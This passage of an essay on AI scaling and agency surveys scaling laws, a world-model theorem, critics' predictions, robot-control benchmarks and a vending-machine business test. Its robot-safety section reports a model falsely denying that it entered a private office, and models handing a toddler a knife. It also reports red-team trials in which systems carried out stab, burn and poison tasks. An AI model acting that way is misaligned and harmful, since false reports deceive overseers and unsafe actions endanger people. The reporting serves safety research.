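| Ten times larger, corrected constants | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

The two sets of constants predict a similar loss, but the original fit implies that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found their practical advice to be robust. The individual constants are much less certain. B has a standard error of 1,293, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the range of starting values in the fitting procedure as entirely heuristic.

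A hundred times more computation lowers the loss by only about 4%, although it removes more than half of the loss that training can remove. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss L, falls from 7.2 to 6.6. The larger model is therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.6 equally likely tokens instead of 7.2.

The formula does not specify what a model with a perplexity of 6.6 can do. The loss is an average over the text, so two models could have the same loss even if one was better at recalling football results and the other at following an argument. Even a large improvement in planning might barely change the loss, just as the use of "he" and "she" barely changed gwern's figures. Gwern himself noted that GPT-3's raw scores would not have led a reader to expect its most surprising abilities.

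Perplexity may still be a useful measure of overall progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed using it to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. But the Chinchilla law predicts error on text, so supporters of scaling need a further argument that reducing this error will produce an agent that can run a company.

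### How training could select for missing abilities

On this view, developers need not build in an ability that a system requires to succeed, because training will favour whatever internal calculations lead to success. Christiano made this argument about causal reasoning.

Arithmetic is a simple case. There are a million pairs of numbers between 0 and 999, and a network might memorise many of their sums. Each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100, but the rule for carrying stays the same. Gwern suggested that memorised answers do well early in training, but that with enough varied examples the simplest accurate predictor is one that performs the addition.

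Some evidence for this view comes from experiments, described by gwern, in which agents played video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others. When researchers trained them on thousands, they began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern also quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who said of learning to learn that "this is going to happen" if a system has memory and reinforcement learning trains it on a series of related tasks.

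Supporters of this view could argue that a developer can train strategic abstraction by rewarding a model for completing projects that take a simulated month. Models that forget the goal, or stick to a plan after it has stopped making sense, would fail more often. If the projects are varied enough, no memorised plan would work for all of them, so training would favour the ability to plan.

Reward selects for an ability only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. There must also be no easier way to earn the reward. AlphaStar could reach Grandmaster without much strategic reasoning, so its training did little to select for that ability. Selection by reward can explain how an ability might appear without anyone designing it, but the tasks determine which ability appears.

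### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turns part of this argument into a theorem about whether an agent can be good at achieving a wide range of goals without learning how its surroundings work.

Their environment has a limited number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action moves it to another state with a fixed probability P. It can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate P̂ of each of these probabilities.

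A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer and report the fault. Richens and colleagues call an agent competent if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They assume nothing about its design or training. They prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out a world model with an error of at most

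|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works 80% of the time and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 19 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 6 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. Even with δ at 0.9, which allows the agent to be only a tenth as successful as the best one, the error is at most 6 points for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore contain accurate information about its surroundings, even if it often fails.

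The proof extracts this information by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot is pushing a stiff door that swings shut after each attempt. An experimenter tells it to choose between two outcomes for the next 100 pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot has to show its choice by its first action. If k is 20, a competent robot chooses "more than 20". The experimenter then repeats the question with higher values of k. If the robot switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 80, its choices imply that a push works about 80% of the time. The experimenter gets this estimate without looking inside the robot or asking it for a probability.

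Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered its world model with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

In a second theorem, however, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is perfect. A robot that only has to open a door at the next moment needs to know whether pushing or pulling works better, but not how often either works. So a system that does well at short tasks may have no world model, and its success is no evidence that it could manage a long project. The model trained on New York taxi directions fits this pattern.

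The theorem helps the case for scaling because it implies that if training produces an agent that is good at long and varied goals, it will also produce a world model, without a designer having to add one. But the theorem doesn't show that more training will produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues say that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and they see their result as a reason to consider systems with an explicit world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem in support of explicit world models. It argues that world modelling is a missing piece in language-model agents and describes a model trained specifically to predict how an agent's environment will respond.

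The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. It also assumes the agent can always see its whole situation, whereas a firm cannot see its rivals' plans. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one.

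More importantly for Constantin's argument, the agent in the proof is given the states from the start and learns how likely it is to move from one to another. The proof does not address how a system would come to divide the world into categories such as customers, rivals and contracts, or what it should do when those categories stop fitting.

### Data, rewards and single skills

A limited supply of text would limit what pretraining can achieve. LeCun estimated that nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. With 30 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla scaling law attributes about 0.025 of the loss to the limited amount of text, which a larger model can't reduce. Under that law, pretraining on this text could lower the loss from Chinchilla's 1.97 to 1.84 at best. Other kinds of data could make up for the shortage, but the case for scaling then depends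 more on reinforcement learning.

Amodei accepts that people learn from far fewer words than models do. He guesses that models need more data because pretraining does some of what evolution did for humans, whose brains don't start out blank. He doubts that the difference matters in practice, because trained models learn quickly from what is in their input.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is harder to provide for strategic decisions because nobody can check them as quickly as a proof. Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said that models already transfer a good deal from tasks that can be verified to those that are hard to verify, but gave no figures.

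Progress on checkable tasks has been fast. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time already looked too conservative by early March. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years, provided they are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the forecast drops to tasks that would take a person hours or days. Wiblin (2026) counts the difference between such clean tasks and messy real-world work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

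The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised another objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, developers will have to keep teaching them one skill after another, which nobody can do for every job.

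When Patel put this to him, Amodei replied that the aim is not to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, but GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the internet. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices with roughly the right numbers without being trained to. He expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics and code to many other tasks. The analogy is reasonable, but the internet already contained broad text, whereas people have to build each new reinforcement learning environment. Developers could test for generalisation by measuring whether each new skill needs less training than the last.

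### Ruthenis's predictions

Thane Ruthenis combined these objections in the essay *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He accepted the scaling laws but pointed out that they measure perplexity, not real-world usefulness. In his view, language models solve problems close to those in their training data and generalise much less than people think. He argued that agency requires staying on course when a task becomes too complex for any memorised template, and he saw almost no progress on this since GPT-3.5.

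Unusually for a critic, he made predictions that others could check:

| Prediction in March 2025 | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 bring small improvements and nothing "paradigm-shifting" | By 2029 | Wrong about GPT-6 in mathematics |
| Models probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark | End of 2025 | Happened in 2026 |
| Longer reasoning does not lead to mathematics being "solved" | None | Looks increasingly doubtful |
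| Reinforcement learning does not generalise far beyond easily checked tasks | None | Disputed |
| Rival views of AI progress lose their plausibility | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Language models are useful tools, but do not become AGI or autonomous engineers | 2030s | Undecided |
| Someone finds a different approach that leads to AGI | Probably the 2030s | Undecided |

His prediction about GPT-5 is hard to judge because he meant models trained with vastly more computation, while OpenAI gave the name to a system built on GPT-4o. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-5 a small step from the models just before it but a very large one from the original GPT-4. Some later evidence fits Ruthenis's claim that benchmark scores and usefulness would diverge. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor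 but less useful in many ways.

His view has held up much worse in mathematics. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for weeks (quoted by Willison). The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. In November, Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many people considered the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

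Ruthenis had also predicted that reports of AI systems making discoveries by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. That prediction no longer holds for mathematics, even if people chose some of the problems and worked with the models. He wrote that if mathematics were solved, he would not know what followed and his other predictions might fail. Mathematics has not strictly been solved, since many problems remain open, but it has come close enough that his forecasts for the 2030s deserve less confidence than they did in 2025. His doubts about tasks without a checker are less affected, because mathematics has the best checkers.

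In a September 2025 comment on Mowshowitz's article, Ruthenis said he was more certain than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He had been using them for mathematics and programming and found them worse than he expected at understanding what was going on. He compared the AI industry to Cyc, a project that tried to build intelligence by having experts write down what they know. Cyc reached 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. He argued that AI companies were again paying experts to supply knowledge piece by piece in the hope that general intelligence would follow.

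The comparison with Cyc works best for training environments that teach a single program or website. An important difference is that Cyc could contain only rules that people knew how to state, whereas training can find methods that nobody has described, as it must have done in models that prove theorems no human had proved.

Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform the world or cause a catastrophe, but he insisted that even then they would not be AGI. He imagined an enormous flowchart listing what a generally intelligent being would do in every situation. It would behave like a general intelligence without containing the right algorithm, and a smaller chart would be a worse imitation. Under a definition of AGI based on performance, however, a system that behaved like a general intelligence would qualify. His remaining objection is that imitation good enough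 to match people on new problems would take an impractical amount of computation. He expected this to be true but acknowledged that he might be wrong.

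## Can general-purpose models act in the physical world?

Researchers can use robots to test these arguments without first agreeing on what counts as understanding. If a model has learned only to describe how people load a dishwasher, a robot it controls will fail to load one. The outcome also depends on how developers connect the model to the robot, which they do in three main ways. They can train a vision-language-action model (VLA) to turn images and instructions directly into movements, put a reasoning model in charge of a VLA, or let a general-purpose model control the robot by issuing commands or writing a program.

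### A VLA with a trained action part

Early VLAs output movements as tokens, just as language models output text. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided each dimension of a movement into 256 steps and represented each step by a token. This let a language model produce movements using what it had learned from the web about objects and instructions. But the steps are coarse. If 256 steps cover a joint's 180-degree range, each step is 0.7 degrees, which moves the end of a 70-centimetre arm by almost 9 millimetres. Generating the tokens one at a time is also slow.

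In October 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which joins a vision-language model to a smaller network called an action expert. The vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction. The action expert takes that model's internal features and the robot's joint positions as input and produces a block of 50 movements, enough for about a second. The robot carries out some of them, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

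The action expert learns from recordings of people operating robots. Let A be a block of movements from a recording and ε a block of random numbers of the same size. Training mixes them, using a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

In this method, called flow matching, the expert receives x and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the random numbers to the real movement. When the robot is working, the expert starts from new random numbers and takes ten small steps in the direction it predicts.

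Starting from random numbers helps when there is more than one good way to do something. Suppose people reached around a cup on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half. A network that had learned to output the average movement would send the arm straight into the cup. With flow matching, some starting numbers lead to movements around the left and others to movements around the right.

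An untrained action expert makes large errors at first. If training uses those errors to adjust the vision-language model as well, it can damage the model's knowledge of language and objects. A robot told to pick up a spoon might then pick up whatever it usually picked up in training. In 2025 Physical Intelligence described a method for preventing this damage, called knowledge insulation. The action expert can use the model's features, but its errors cannot change the model. The model still learns about robots through separate training in predicting movements as tokens, while it continues to train on answering questions about pictures.

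With knowledge insulation, developers can give a model a new kind of output without overwriting most of what it knew. But how well the robot moves still depends on which movements people recorded. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cites this as a reason vision-language-action models (VLAs) have trouble with tasks and places missing from their training.

### A reasoning model that directs a VLA

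Mistakes can also compound over long tasks. A robot that copies recorded movements may make a small mistake and end up in a position that nobody recorded, where it is likely to make a bigger one. A VLA takes new pictures every second or so, so the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) goes too far in arguing that VLAs cannot recover from such errors because they act without checking the results. But a VLA usually has no separate step for working out that the plate is in the wrong rack and that the plan needs to change.

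A reasoning model can provide that step. In Google's SayCan, an early example from 2022, a language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be, and a second network estimated whether the skill would work in the present scene. The robot used the skill with the highest value of

P(useful | instruction) × P(works | scene)

For example, someone might ask the robot to deal with a spilled drink. The language model might score "wipe the table" at 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" at 0.3. If the robot isn't holding a sponge, wiping has perhaps a 10% chance of working and picking up the sponge a 90% chance. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the sponge first.

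In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics system, a reasoning model studies the scene, divides the task into steps and checks whether each one has worked. It sends each step as a sentence to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which moves the robot. In Figure's Helix, a slow vision-language model instead sends a list of numbers to a controller that runs 200 times a second, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's first GR00T model, from 2025, is similarly divided into a slow part and a fast one.

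A sentence loses detail, as a caption does, so the VLA has to find the mug's handle itself. A list of numbers can keep that detail if the two parts have been trained together, but people can't read it.

### A general-purpose model at the controls

The third method needs no network trained to move robots. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) describes a very simple version used at the University of São Paulo. GPT-5.1 had to find a toy penguin and touch it using a small wheeled robot. The robot sent the model a picture, and the model wrote a short explanation and chose one command, either to drive forwards or backwards for some number of seconds or to turn by some number of degrees. The robot carried out the command, took another picture and sent it back with all the earlier pictures and explanations. This continued until the model declared the mission accomplished.

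The robot touched the penguin in four of five attempts. In the other, it got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensor to feel. In one run it drove so far that the penguin left the camera's view, and the model correctly turned left to look for it. A few steps later, the model mistook a more distant penguin for the first one. When the task was to knock the penguin over, the robot hit it, backed up so the camera could show whether it had fallen, and hit it again. It fully succeeded in only two of five attempts at this task.

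Spinelli and Martins see this as a challenge to the view that physical understanding requires a body. Ten runs with a toy are not much evidence, and OpenAI has not fully disclosed GPT-5.1's training data. Still, reversing to check on the penguin is the kind of correction that acting in the physical world requires, and nobody had trained the model to drive this robot.

Zhang and colleagues set a harder task, controlling two simulated arms. At each turn the model receives three camera images, the positions of the grippers and joints, and a written record of what has happened so far. It must give up or specify where a gripper should go, how it should turn and whether it should open or close. Ordinary software works out the joint angles and rejects invalid targets. The researchers left out ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place" because these would have solved part of the task for the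 model.

A capable model can also write some of the software that connects it to a robot. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program that sends targets to the robot's arms 30 times a second and stops the arms if something is unsafe. It then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time, looking at new pictures in between.

Finally, a model can write the whole program in advance, an approach called code as policies. The program might find a plug in the camera image, lower the gripper over it, carry it to the socket and push it in. Once the program works, the robot can run it without the model.

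Differences in how researchers connect models to robots make results hard to compare. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study of Claude models in which performance depended strongly on this connection. A low score may therefore reflect a poor connection, a poor model, or both.

### GPT-6 Astra on 42 tasks

Before September 2026, general-purpose models were nearly useless at direct control. In an Anthropic study cited by Zhang and colleagues, frontier models made increasing progress through the stages of 40 simulated tasks, but completed between 0 and 5.5% of them. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Robocurve, a robotics evaluation group, and others soon published strong results on real robots, though on small sets of tasks they had chosen themselves.

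Zhang and colleagues compared Astra with specialised systems on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks with a public ranking. Astra attempted each task 50 times and completed 22.48% of its 2,100 attempts, placing it above all 40 specialised systems in the ranking. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a successor to π0, averaged 6.91%. The other general-purpose models used the same controls as Astra, but GPT-5.5 completed only 0.88% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%, so the software that turned targets into joint movements cannot explain Astra's success.

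The averages conceal a very uneven set of abilities. DM0.5 was the best of the specialised systems.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Astra led in only two of the five categories. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 leads by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised systems did not. The ranking is good evidence that a general-purpose model had become competitive, but not that it was the better robot controller overall.

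Individual tasks show the same division. Astra arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised system did so in more than 5%. It solved equations with blocks in 40% of attempts, and the specialised systems never did. But Astra built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised system. In one game with tiles, Astra picked out the tile that matched its opponent's but did not complete the task in any of its 50 attempts, while a specialised system completed it 90% of the time.

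Many of Astra's failures were errors of a few millimetres or a fraction of a second. It approached objects at the wrong angle, lifted them too little or knocked down the tower while reaching for the next block. Zhang and colleagues call this a limit of physical common sense, but they acknowledge that the cause might be poor perception or the controls they gave Astra, which had no direct measurement of depth.

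In 340 matched comparisons, showing Astra one demonstration of the task lowered its overall success rate. Astra sometimes corrected itself when something disturbed the scene, but the researchers selected these examples and do not know how common they were. On real hardware, its unsafe movements damaged equipment, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the researchers had to halt those trials.

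### Programs that run without the model

Writing a program in advance has produced much higher success rates, on tasks that the model had time to practise. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) had a coding agent develop one program for each of eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. The agent used Claude Opus 5.5, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). The researchers then froze the programs and ran each one 30 times without the model or a person directing the robot. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%).

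The robot plugged in a charger in every trial, nested cups in 28, uncapped a bottle in 27 and packed bread, the hardest task, in 25. The average time for a task ranged from 0.97 to 2.27 minutes. The programs still used the cameras to adjust to where an object was, but their rules stayed the same.

The agent developed each program by trying it on the robot, examining what had gone wrong and revising the code. It could ask a person to guide the arms through the task by hand, which gave it a video and a record of the arms' positions. It could also build a simulation to check things such as whether an approach path would hit something. People could reset the scene up to ten times per task, not counting the resets needed for demonstrations.

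The researchers had settled on this method after comparing six ways of developing the charger program:

| Help available to the agent | Successes in 30 trials | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Advice and video of a person's hands, on request | 73.3% | 3.8 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | 86.7% | 3.7 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53.3% | 7.2 hours |
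| Robot demonstrations, then practice only in simulation | 0% | 3.5 hours |
| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation, whenever wanted | 100% | 2.6 hours |

The agent did better when it could ask for a demonstration after running into a problem, perhaps because it then knew what to look for. In the RoboDojo tests, Astra received its single demonstration before it tried anything. But each row comes from only one development run, and 30 trials of one program are weak evidence of how the next program would perform. Robot demonstrations and video differ by four successes, which is about what chance alone might produce.

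The zero is harder to explain by chance. The program the agent developed in simulation could not even grasp the plug. The simulated pictures were cleaner than real ones, and the real depth sensor has blind areas at close range that the simulation did not reproduce. This result fits Constantin's expectation that an AI working only from digital data would not invent things that worked on the first attempt. However, the agent did much better after only a few hours with a real robot, which is far less physical experience than a person gets in childhood.

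The 92.1% is not comparable with Astra's 22.48% on RoboDojo, because Astra faced each task without practice, whereas the coding agent had hours to work, human demonstrations and repeated attempts at the same task. EconoTimes points out that the study did not test the programs under new conditions. A frozen program may fail if someone moves the socket to a wall or brings a different plug. The agent could presumably write a new program, but it would need the robot again. In this system, the agent exercises agency in the physical world mostly during development, when it notices a failure and decides what to try next.

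### A robot dog and a simulated humanoid

Anthropic measured how quickly models were gaining this kind of skill. In August 2025 it gave two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, a four-legged robot and a series of tasks. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. The only human help was plugging in a laptop, typing the first prompt and approving commands.

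On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the faster team. Its times varied little over three trials. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude and was at least as successful.

These were mostly programming tasks, such as reading the dog's camera and laser sensor and detecting a beach ball. Opus 4.7 failed the last task, which was to have the dog bring the ball back by itself. The dog got behind the ball and pushed it, but without enough control to bring it back. People using a hand-held controller managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball going off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues say the improvement came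 from general scaling, with no concerted effort to train the models for robotics. They also note that none of the tasks required the model to design low-level control, such as how the legs should move.

Tasks that require walking, looking around and using two hands at once are a more demanding test. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and objects, keeping only the notes and code it had written. This tests whether a model can learn something about its body and write it down in a usable form.

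GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, with 43 full successes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package on the way. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

The models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry went into the washing machine. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, since the models had little trouble working out a sum or finding a checkmate compared with picking up a shirt. Cloth is harder to handle than piano keys or abacus beads, which stay in predictable positions, because it changes shape in the hand. This makes folding a towel a good test of physical-world agency.

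### The Robot Intelligence Index

No single benchmark covers all these abilities, so the evaluation company Playground combines several in what it calls the Robot Intelligence Index. The index is similar to a chess rating. If two systems have ratings R₁ and R₂, the odds that the first outscores the second on the same benchmark are

10^((R₁ − R₂) / 400)

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) ranks general-purpose models first and second as of 23 November 2026, ahead of every dedicated robot controller. In its ratings, every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2051 and π0 about 1250, so Astra's odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days, which made the leader's odds about five times higher against any rival whose rating stayed the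 same.

The odds are about which system scores higher, and even the higher score may be low. A system that always completed 12% of tasks would win every comparison with one that always completed 10%, and could earn a much higher rating despite being only slightly more useful. Playground also gives a more direct measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes in at least four out of five attempts. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, this share grew from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November. It had risen from 17% to 25% over the whole previous year.

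Some of Astra's weaknesses in the RoboDojo study may already be out of date. The study tested the September model, and Playground found that the leading model's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in the following three months, after a year without measurable progress. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the achievements of the company's November models. Playground offers to evaluate developers' models, so it benefits from interest in its index, and developers benefit from presenting their own models favorably. But Artificial Analysis ran its own tests on a humanoid and also ranked these two models first and second.

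### One success in ten

Real robots remain much harder. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a version of RoboDojo with physical robots, the best general-purpose model fully finishes about one in ten. According to Playground, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees alone.

These figures apparently include the failed attempts before each success. Playground expects them to fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if the only change is that the model learns to succeed nine times in ten, so a single attempt must already take and cost about that much. But for someone who wants the table cleared, ten attempts at $12 are no better than one at $115, and some failures would break a plate.

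Slow reactions are a separate problem. In the *VICTR* pilot, Astra planned up to three seconds of movement before it looked again. A glass dropped from 90 centimetres hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. A controller that runs 200 times a second can make about 85 corrections in that time, while Astra may not be able to make any. Frozen programs avoid the delay because they run without calling the model, but they can react only in ways that the model planned beforehand.

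*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* rates how independently a robot can work on a scale from level 0, direct remote control, to level 5, full autonomy anywhere. At level 3, a robot follows instructions in ordinary language and carries out multi-step tasks, but a person must be ready to step in when asked. At level 4, it completes long tasks within a given area of work with nobody on site. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation at level 4 across a broad area of work. On this scale, a robot that loads a dishwasher in one kitchen while an engineer watches is at most at level 3, even if it never fails.

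### Combining the model with a specialist

General-purpose models are good at deciding what to do and specialised controllers are good at moving, so an obvious step is to use both. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared Astra issuing a robot's commands itself with Astra working with a controller trained on robot data. It covered six areas, including dexterous hands, navigation and humanoid robots. Astra led the comparisons in local navigation, but the combined systems did better overall in several of the object-handling studies.

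In some successful cases, Astra prepared the scene so that the controller's next action would work, and did not have to direct it through every movement. For instance, if a controller can lift a box only from the front, the model could turn the box round first. *VICTR* similarly concluded from its pilot that Astra was already a capable planner for handling objects and that physical execution was the bottleneck.

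These results count against the claim that no added component would supply physical-world agency, since adding one such component, a trained controller, made Astra better at pursuing physical goals. The combination still falls far short of a capable human, and critics can reply that a better controller may not close the gap. But to support their claim, they would also need to explain why further components or training would leave the gap open, and the robot results of late 2026 suggest no such reason.

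The results are also a problem for LeCun's position. If a system had to learn from the physical world before it could act there, the leading models should have done worse than systems trained on robot data, but by November they ranked higher. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, which would complicate the comparison. The results fit the more modest claim that physical experience is an efficient way to learn. DM0.5 had four times Astra's success rate on precise tasks, and the charger program failed completely until the agent could practise on the robot.

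### Safe in conversation, unsafe with a robot

A household robot has to notice when a toddler can reach a knife, as well as carry things without dropping them. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. They first described each situation in text and recorded what the model would do, then gave the model control of a simulated robot in the same situation.

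The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when operating the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so one should not expect the same failure rates in a home. But the results show that a model's answers about a situation can be a poor guide to how it acts when it has to recognize the situation from pictures.

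Some failures were not caused by poor perception. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a larger benchmark, found the same gap in other models. It uses 91 simulated household scenes in which an ordinary instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave when a cat is in the way of the door. When the researchers asked directly whether an instruction was risky, ten of twelve general-purpose models identified the risk in more than 87% of cases. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. Harm was most common when only the picture showed the danger, and in about half of the harmful cases the model never mentioned the danger or the victim.

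The eight VLAs in the study almost never refused harmful instructions. They did little harm only because they could seldom carry out the instructions. Training on the tasks made them more skilled, so they did more harm.

Models have also carried out plainly harmful instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a Robocurve test in which three systems controlled real robot arms. In 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks, the systems explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of its 100 trials and refused two, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

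The microwave results suggest a partial remedy. If a model recognises most dangers when asked about them, a developer could add a separate check that asks the model whether each movement is dangerous before the robot makes it. The check would slow the robot further and miss any danger the camera did not show. Popular AI concludes that the machine itself needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a cap on the gripper's force would protect the cat even if the model hadn't noticed it.

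## Can current models form and hold a strategy in the real world?

Most of the robot tests lasted minutes, but a strategy takes weeks or months to carry out. A single good decision is little evidence that an agent has a strategy.

An agent with strategic abstraction would choose its own sub-goals. If it took over a struggling shop, it might work out, without being told, that it needed a cheaper supplier. It would also notice when an assumption behind its plan had failed. If sales fell, it would have to decide whether this was one bad week or whether the office next door had closed for good. It would keep pursuing the same goal for weeks or months, and remember in November why it had signed a contract in March.

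Good results alone do not show that a model can form and hold a strategy, since AlphaStar won most of its games with a few well-practised strategies. A useful test should include surprises and measure success without relying on the agent's own account. No existing test meets every requirement, but several come close enough to be informative.

### A simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, and its score is the money in its account at the end. Without being told which steps to take, it has to find suppliers, order stock by email, negotiate, set prices and pay a daily fee. A run takes many millions of tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds dishonest suppliers and delays to the original.

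Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages over six runs per model, as of September:

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Astra could hardly have done this well if it had kept losing track of the business. But it made about a quarter of what the benchmark's designers calculated a good strategy would make, which was $206 a day for 302 days, or more than $62,000. When they released the benchmark, the designers thought models were getting better at staying coherent but still lacked some of the analytical skill needed for a top score.

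The scores are also only loosely related to general ability. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, which did about as well as the even older Opus 4.7.

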